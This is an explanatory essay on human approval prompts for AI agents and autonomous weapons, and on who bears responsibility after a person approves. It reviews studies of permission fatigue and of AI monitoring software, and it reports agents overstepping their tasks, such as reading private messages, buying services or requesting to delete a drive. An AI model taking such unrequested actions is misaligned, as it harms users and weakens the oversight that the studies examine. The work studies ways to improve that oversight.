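The consequence statement didn't help when a violation depended on several linked steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the statement. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which would make people suspicious. Developers who see a dangerous request once a month may be much less alert. The consequence statements in the experiment were also always correct. In a separate test without participants, the monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. Hossain and colleagues want to test what people do when the statement is wrong, because a confidently worded but false statement could itself cause automation bias.

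The drone's request about the truck already states the action and the expected harm. The pirate mission's question about classifications stated neither, so it would need a warning that approval may lead to an attack.

### Rules that only postpone the question

Users could also settle some questions before the agent starts work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

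One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, the smallest share of any group. The group that decided on everything blocked 60 per cent, and the group with the automated reviewer blocked 54 per cent. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rule-writers and the group that decided on everything remained statistically reliable.

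Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. When asked about an excessive action, these participants approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed every action by hand.

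Yan's experiment doesn't explain this difference. Writing rules may have made people feel safer, but participants in all three groups reported a high level of control. Part of the difference could come from who answered the requests, because people who chose "never" for a category did not see requests in it. But that can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since the total includes what the "never" rules stopped.

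Some participants also approved actions they had earlier said they would never want. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether they would want the assistant to take certain actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" still chose an "ask" rule and later received a request for that action. They approved the request in 24 of those cases. They may have reconsidered rather than been careless, and not every excessive action was obviously harmful. For example, calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as going too far, yet every rule-writer who received that request approved it.

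People preferred "ask" partly because the categories were broad. Someone who forbids all spending can't have the assistant book a ride to the airport. But none of the tasks required private information, and 23 of the 35 rule-writers still chose "ask" for it, while only 10 chose "never". That was a reasonable choice, since they didn't know in advance what the day's tasks would be.

Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Participants who wrote rules spent 129 seconds on approvals, including writing the rules, compared with 142 seconds for the group that decided on everything. The difference was not statistically reliable. Rules might save more time over weeks of use, because people write them only once.

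A commander's order to ask before attacking anything within 200 metres of a house is also an "ask" rule. It guarantees that somebody will be asked, but not that they will answer well. The order should forbid outright any attack that the commander would never accept, such as one on a house with children visible outside.

### What developers say about their own habits

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and almost half (47.7 per cent) said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained that careful reading defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

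About three-quarters of developers said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. They were more willing to approve read-only or sandboxed access. One interviewee, who described an agent that asked to delete the computer's main drive, asks agents to justify any deletion and prefers to delete things personally.

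A third of respondents admitted becoming less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because a tired user may click "yes" to requests they would otherwise refuse. A system that learns permissions from past answers could then treat those approvals as permission in every later session.

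The survey can't show how well people's stated habits match what they do. Many of Anthropic's testers would presumably also have said they check dangerous commands, yet 86 per cent approved one. The interviews are more useful for showing what people look for. Developers judge a request partly by whether it fits the task they gave the agent, and a prompt that displays only a command doesn't show them that task. Hossain and colleagues' third and fourth prompts addressed this by showing the user's original restriction.

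### Better decisions or just more work?

The formula for the truck, 8(1 − *r*) − 20*a* − *c*, gives a rough idea of whether a better prompt is worth the operator's time. Suppose the penalty for asking (*c*) is again 1, and drone operators wrongly refuse good strikes (*r*) and wrongly approve bad ones (*a*) as often as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made the same mistakes. Asking would then be worth:

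- −4.7 with the short description
- −2.5 with the exact command
- −0.5 with the full log
- +1.0 with the stated consequence

Holding fire is worth 0, so asking for approval would be better than holding fire only with the last prompt. Volunteers checking office tasks are a poor substitute for drone operators, and the gain from the last step is uncertain. But the calculation shows that a prompt can give people better information and still leave them making too many mistakes to justify an attack. An operator as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would bring the value of asking down to about −10, even if they never refused a good strike.

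The best-supported change to approval requests is to show the exact action, the limits the person originally set and the relevant history. This takes more time and effort, so it makes sense to reserve it for actions that could do serious harm. Stating the consequences probably makes the extra information easier to use. Writing broad rules, mostly "ask" rules, added a task at the start without improving decisions. "Allow" and "never" rules do spare people later questions, provided the rules are narrow enough to be right.

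Sending fewer requests could plausibly reduce fatigue, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts. But in Yan's experiment, people who received 10 requests blocked no more of the excessive actions than people who received 18. Eighteen requests may be too few for a habit to form, so a fair test would randomly assign people to receive few or many requests over several days.

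The falling aircraft needs a different prompt, because the operator has only 25 seconds and half of the decisions with a stated consequence took longer than 33. The operator has no time to read a history of the flight. The screen should show the default site, the alternative and the time left, in a window that the operator can't overlook. Before anyone relies on the window, designers can test with an eye-tracker whether operators notice it.

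## Who is responsible after a person approves?

One reason to require a person to approve an attack is that they can then answer for it. But if the operator spent ten seconds looking at a picture that the software had already labelled, it is less clear what they can fairly answer for.

### The responsibility gap

People usually assign responsibility for a machine according to who controlled it. To be responsible for an action, a person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of a candle. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down their house, they are responsible, because everyone knows what a candle normally does, so its owner can control it. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

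Machines that learn don't fit this rule well. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses those records to choose its route. The rover then drives into a hole. The operators on Earth did not steer it there. The programmers can say that their algorithm was sensible and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. There is a *responsibility gap* when nobody had enough control over what a machine did to be fairly held responsible for it.

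Society can absorb the loss of a rover as an accident. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that it can't treat deaths in war this way. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers who might take the blame instead:

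- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. They also can't control what a learning machine does later, much as parents can't control their grown-up children.
- The commander who sent the aircraft would be responsible for an artillery shell that missed. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander.
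- The machine can't take the blame because nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real choices without being fully responsible for them, and whose commanders don't fully control them. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and that the enemy's families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. He therefore considers a weapon unethical if it typically leaves nobody responsible.

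Human Rights Watch (2015) points out that commanders are legally liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. A commander whose robot did something unforeseeable would therefore usually escape liability.

Sparrow's aircraft has reasons of its own, but the drone above the truck can create a responsibility gap without any, because it learned to recognise launchers from examples and nobody can say which truck it will mistake for one. However, a commander who knows that the software is wrong one time in five and uses it anyway has accepted that risk. Matthias rejects this kind of answer because knowing how often lifts work well doesn't settle who is responsible for the one that fails. But artillery crews also have only statistics about where their shells will land, and people still hold them responsible. The gap is therefore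 narrower than it first seems, and mostly concerns errors that nobody had reason to expect.

### Does approval close the gap?

The obvious reply is to have a person approve every attack. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias calls a similar idea "the trivial solution". A specialist could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the software is meant for rural areas that have no specialist. He writes that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine.

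An autonomous system can be useful even if a person must review its choices. A drone that searches a valley for six hours still saves work if a person then spends two minutes on each target it finds. Matthias argues more persuasively that supervision is impossible if the machine has information its supervisor lacks, or acts too fast for the supervisor to follow.

Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term. He doubts it will last, because battles are getting faster, enemies can jam radio links, and an army that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. This is a prediction about what armies will do, not an objection to approval. His other argument applies even while people make the final decision. Fighter pilots may rely on software that turns sensor data into icons marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, the pilot's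 decision depends on one the software had already made.

Approving an action makes someone responsible for taking the risk, but not for errors in the evidence about how large it was. Suppose a screen shows 85 per cent confidence that a truck is a launcher, the operator approves an attack, and the truck turns out to be a lorry carrying pipes. An operator who understood the figure is responsible for accepting a 15 per cent risk of error. But if the software should have reported 40 per cent, the operator isn't responsible for that mistake unless they had some reason to doubt the number.

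Good records can help investigators separate the two. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that AI systems can make them easier to trace by recording the information considered and the options rejected. Such a record could show that the screen displayed 85 per cent, but not whether the operator could have known the figure was wrong.

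### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that neither the programmers nor the machine can take the blame. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a general or president agrees beforehand to accept the blame for whatever the machines do. They compare this to a ship's captain, who answers for the crew as part of the job. Someone who faces punishment would have a strong reason to check the machines before using them. If nobody is willing to accept the blame, nobody should deploy the machines.

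They consider Arkin's responsibility adviser, with its signed acceptance, irrelevant because it restricts what the robot may do, whereas Sparrow's problem concerns robots that can choose their own ends. That objection is philosophically fair, but it matters little for the drone above the truck, which has no ends of its own.

The weakness of a blank check is that agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty. If a mother agreed to go to prison for any crime her adult son committed, a court that jailed her would be punishing the wrong person. Champagne and Tonkens reply that a person who freely consents can be responsible without a causal link to the harm. But a captain who takes responsibility for a crew usually has some causal link to what the crew does, because the captain trains and disciplines them. The blank check works better as an incentive to be careful than as an account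 of who deserves punishment.

Champagne and Tonkens' proposal also doesn't justify blaming an ordinary operator. It requires high rank and informed, unforced consent, and a junior operator who can't refuse a shift doesn't give that consent by pressing "yes".

### Tracking and tracing

Governments use the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control and argues that having a person in the loop isn't enough to meet them, since that person might only press a button when a light comes on.

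Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe fear of open spaces may not meet the first condition. They may see someone in the street who needs help and recognise the reason to go out, but be unable to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to whole systems of people and machines.

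Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For a system that checks whether there are children at a target, tracking means that:

- if there were no children, the system would not report any;
- if there were children, the system would report them.

The system's behaviour must also change to suit the reasons these facts give people. Getting the right answer today isn't enough. One image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

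The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use the system and who properly understands both the system and their own responsibility. That person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Likewise, pilots should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot skips the check and later can't avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to that omission. If the pilot did everything properly and the mistake was in the design, responsibility traces back to the designers.

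Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds to approve the attack on the truck. One way to test for tracking is to change the scene and see whether the operator's decision changes. The drone can't see into the house, so the screen looks the same whether the house is empty or has a family inside. The operator would make the same decision either way, however long they looked. To account for a hidden family, the drone needs another source of information, or a rule against firing when nobody knows who is inside. Such a rule would also prevent some attacks beside empty houses, so it doesn't track the facts perfectly, but its errors are much less dangerous to the family.

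The operator's attention matters too. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so their answers depended little on the danger, even though it was on the screen.

Whether the operator is responsible depends on what happened before the 20 seconds began, which the log entry would not show. If someone withheld the software's trial results from the operator, that person is responsible. If a commander required dozens of decisions a day, the commander is at least partly responsible. An operator who could have asked for more time but chose not to is still partly responsible.

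Neither condition requires the system to follow the operator's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count the reasons of designers, commanders and legislators. A falling aircraft could therefore still be under meaningful human control when it does not act on its operator's wish to save relatives at the outpost, if its default reflects the reasons of the public body that set it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account also doesn't settle whether a person must approve each attack. They describe a disagreement between one writer who thinks NATO's targeting procedures are enough and others who insist on a human decision shortly before every attack. Either arrangement could meet or fail the account's conditions.

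They leave some questions open, such as how reliable tracking has to be and whose reasons are relevant. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. The requirement for "at least one" person is rather weak, because one general with a good overall understanding of a weapon might satisfy it for thousands of attacks. A stricter version would require someone who understood the particular risk that led to the death.

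### The commander in the Chinese Room

Hew (2017), in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, argues that a badly designed display can leave a commander unable to bear responsibility at all. He starts from philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room, receives cards with Chinese symbols through a slot, and follows an English rulebook to choose which cards to send back. His answers are correct, so people outside may think he understands Chinese, but he is only matching shapes. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything merely because it produces the right output.

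Hew replaces the man with a commander and the cards with symbols on a screen. The commander might follow a rule such as "if this symbol moves inside the circle, set the flag to true". Someone who applies such rules by rote contributes nothing to the decision, so Hew denies that they are a moral agent, meaning someone who can deserve praise or blame for it. In his view, commanders can be moral agents only if they process information at the level of its meaning and can find out whether the symbols are true.

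Checking the symbols matters most when they come from sensors that make inferences. A video camera shows commanders roughly what they would see in person. Radar software infers that an object exists and displays a symbol for it, and that inference may be wrong. Commanders therefore need a way to check that a sensor is working and that the crew is using it properly. Commanders who could have checked but didn't are still to blame, much as Aristotle thought drunk people are to blame for their ignorance.

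Hew's main case is the *USS Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner took off at 10.17 from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. When the crew sent it an electronic identification request, it replied with a code that civilian aircraft generally used. At 10.20 the equipment reported a second code, which Iranian military aircraft regularly used, and the screen displayed it next to the airliner's symbol, so the crew classified the airliner as military. The equipment was probably still sending requests to aircraft near the airport, though no official inquiry has confirmed this. If so, the display had combined the position of one aircraft with the identity of another.

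A second mix-up arose because the system changed the airliner's number. The *Vincennes* had labelled the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate, the *USS Sides*, had labelled it 4131. The system merged the two records under the frigate's number and gave 4474 to a distant aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. At 10.22 the captain asked, "What is 4474 doing?" He probably meant the aircraft approaching his ship. At least one crew member seems to have typed in the number and found the other aircraft, which was descending and speeding up. This would have made the approaching airliner seem more threatening.

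The mistake with the number fits Hew's argument well, because the crew member looked up the symbol instead of what the captain meant by it. But it doesn't show that the captain resembled the man in the room, because the captain knew that the symbol stood for an aircraft and that firing would kill the people in it. Hew first suspected that the ship's design made the whole command team process symbols without understanding them, but he found this extremely difficult to establish, since nobody can look inside another person's mind. He concluded only that information lost its meaning as it passed between people and machines.

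The requirement that an operator be able to check the symbols is more convincing, though Hew admits that it doesn't follow directly from Searle's argument. An operator who sees "launcher, 85 per cent" understands the words but may have no way to test them. The original video, a second sensor or the software's record in similar conditions would help with that. Hew doesn't claim that these would be enough to make the operator responsible. He also leaves open how to divide responsibility among designers and officials when a commander can't bear it.

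### The moral crumple zone

After real accidents, people often quickly find someone to blame, despite Matthias and Sparrow's worry that nobody will be responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what the system did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

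One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and an indirect reading suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. But the operators had acted on misleading information, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with the pipes.

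Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. This aircraft still had the old ones. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so an accident caused by a bad handover looks like the pilot's failure.

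After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. Uber's self-driving mode had also disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car, which would probably have stopped it in time.

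Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and she doesn't claim that these operators did nothing wrong. Not every operator becomes a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time of that coverage, investigators had spent months on the case. The technicians had no way to see the fault.

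A request for authorisation could easily create a moral crumple zone. The operator's name is in the log, while the decision to buy unreliable software may be recorded in a file that nobody checks. An approval step may therefore prevent very few bad attacks but still give the organisation someone to blame. To make it harder to shift blame onto the operator, the record of each request should also include who set the operator's workload, who accepted the software's error rate, and what the operator knew about that rate.

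### How people blame pilots and machines

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz studied how people assign blame for a lethal strike. They used a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which a missile could stop a suicide bombing but might kill a child. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then launches the missile or cancels the strike.

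The first study recruited 720 people online, each of whom read one version. They said whether the decision was morally wrong, rated the blame from 0 to 100, and explained their answers. Of those who read about the AI, 29 per cent refused to treat a machine as something that could be right or wrong, as did 51 per cent of those who read about the drone. They made comments such as "it's a machine", and Malle and colleagues left them out of the analysis. *AI in the Sky* (2019), a longer version of the research, reports that 72 per cent of people across three studies were willing to judge the AI.

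Among those who remained, few thought either decision was wrong, but the pattern for the pilot differed from that for the machines:

| Who decided | Said cancelling was wrong (%) | Said launching was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26 | 15 |
| AI or drone | 20 | 28 |

Blame followed a similar pattern. The pilot received more blame than the machines for cancelling and slightly less for launching. Malle and colleagues then adjusted for overall differences between agents and between decisions. After this adjustment, blame for cancelling was 7.2 points higher than blame for launching for the pilot, and 7.2 points lower for the machines. The adjustment makes these figures equal and opposite, so they show how the pilot and the machines differed, not how much blame either received. The effect was small, and the AI and the drone did not differ significantly.

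The exclusions weaken the comparison. The analysis excluded half of the people who read about the drone, and those who remained were unusually willing to judge a machine. Most of those excluded gave the machine little or no blame, so including them would have lowered its average blame.

A second study, with 549 people, compared only the pilot and the AI and found the same pattern, with an adjusted difference of 9.6 points in each direction. Before learning what the pilot or machine did, participants in this study and a third, with 556 people, also said what it should do. About 80 to 83 per cent wanted the missile launched, whether the pilot or a machine was deciding. People therefore seemed to apply the same standard to pilots and machines but to blame them differently.

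Malle and colleagues think the chain of command explains this. A pilot who launches is following a decision his superiors approved, which gives him some justification, while a pilot who cancels is going against it. People may see a machine as less bound by the hierarchy. In the third study, the researchers described the drone as "autonomous" only once, and the difference between it and the pilot was no longer statistically significant. They also added a pilot whose commanders had given him full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but the pilot with full authority received only 8.5 points more. This smaller gap fits their explanation, although the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

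In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a later review of research on such life-and-death decisions, Malle and Scheutz (2021) again report that many people are willing to judge machines morally and expect the same decisions from them as from humans. Both worked on the original research, so the review is not independent confirmation.

None of the three studies included a machine that asks a person for approval, so they can't show how people would divide the blame between a drone that proposed an attack and an operator who approved it. They do suggest that an operator may expect more blame for refusing an attack the commanders favour than for approving it, which gives an unsure operator a reason to approve. A commander who wants honest answers should therefore tell operators explicitly, before the mission, that they have full authority to refuse.
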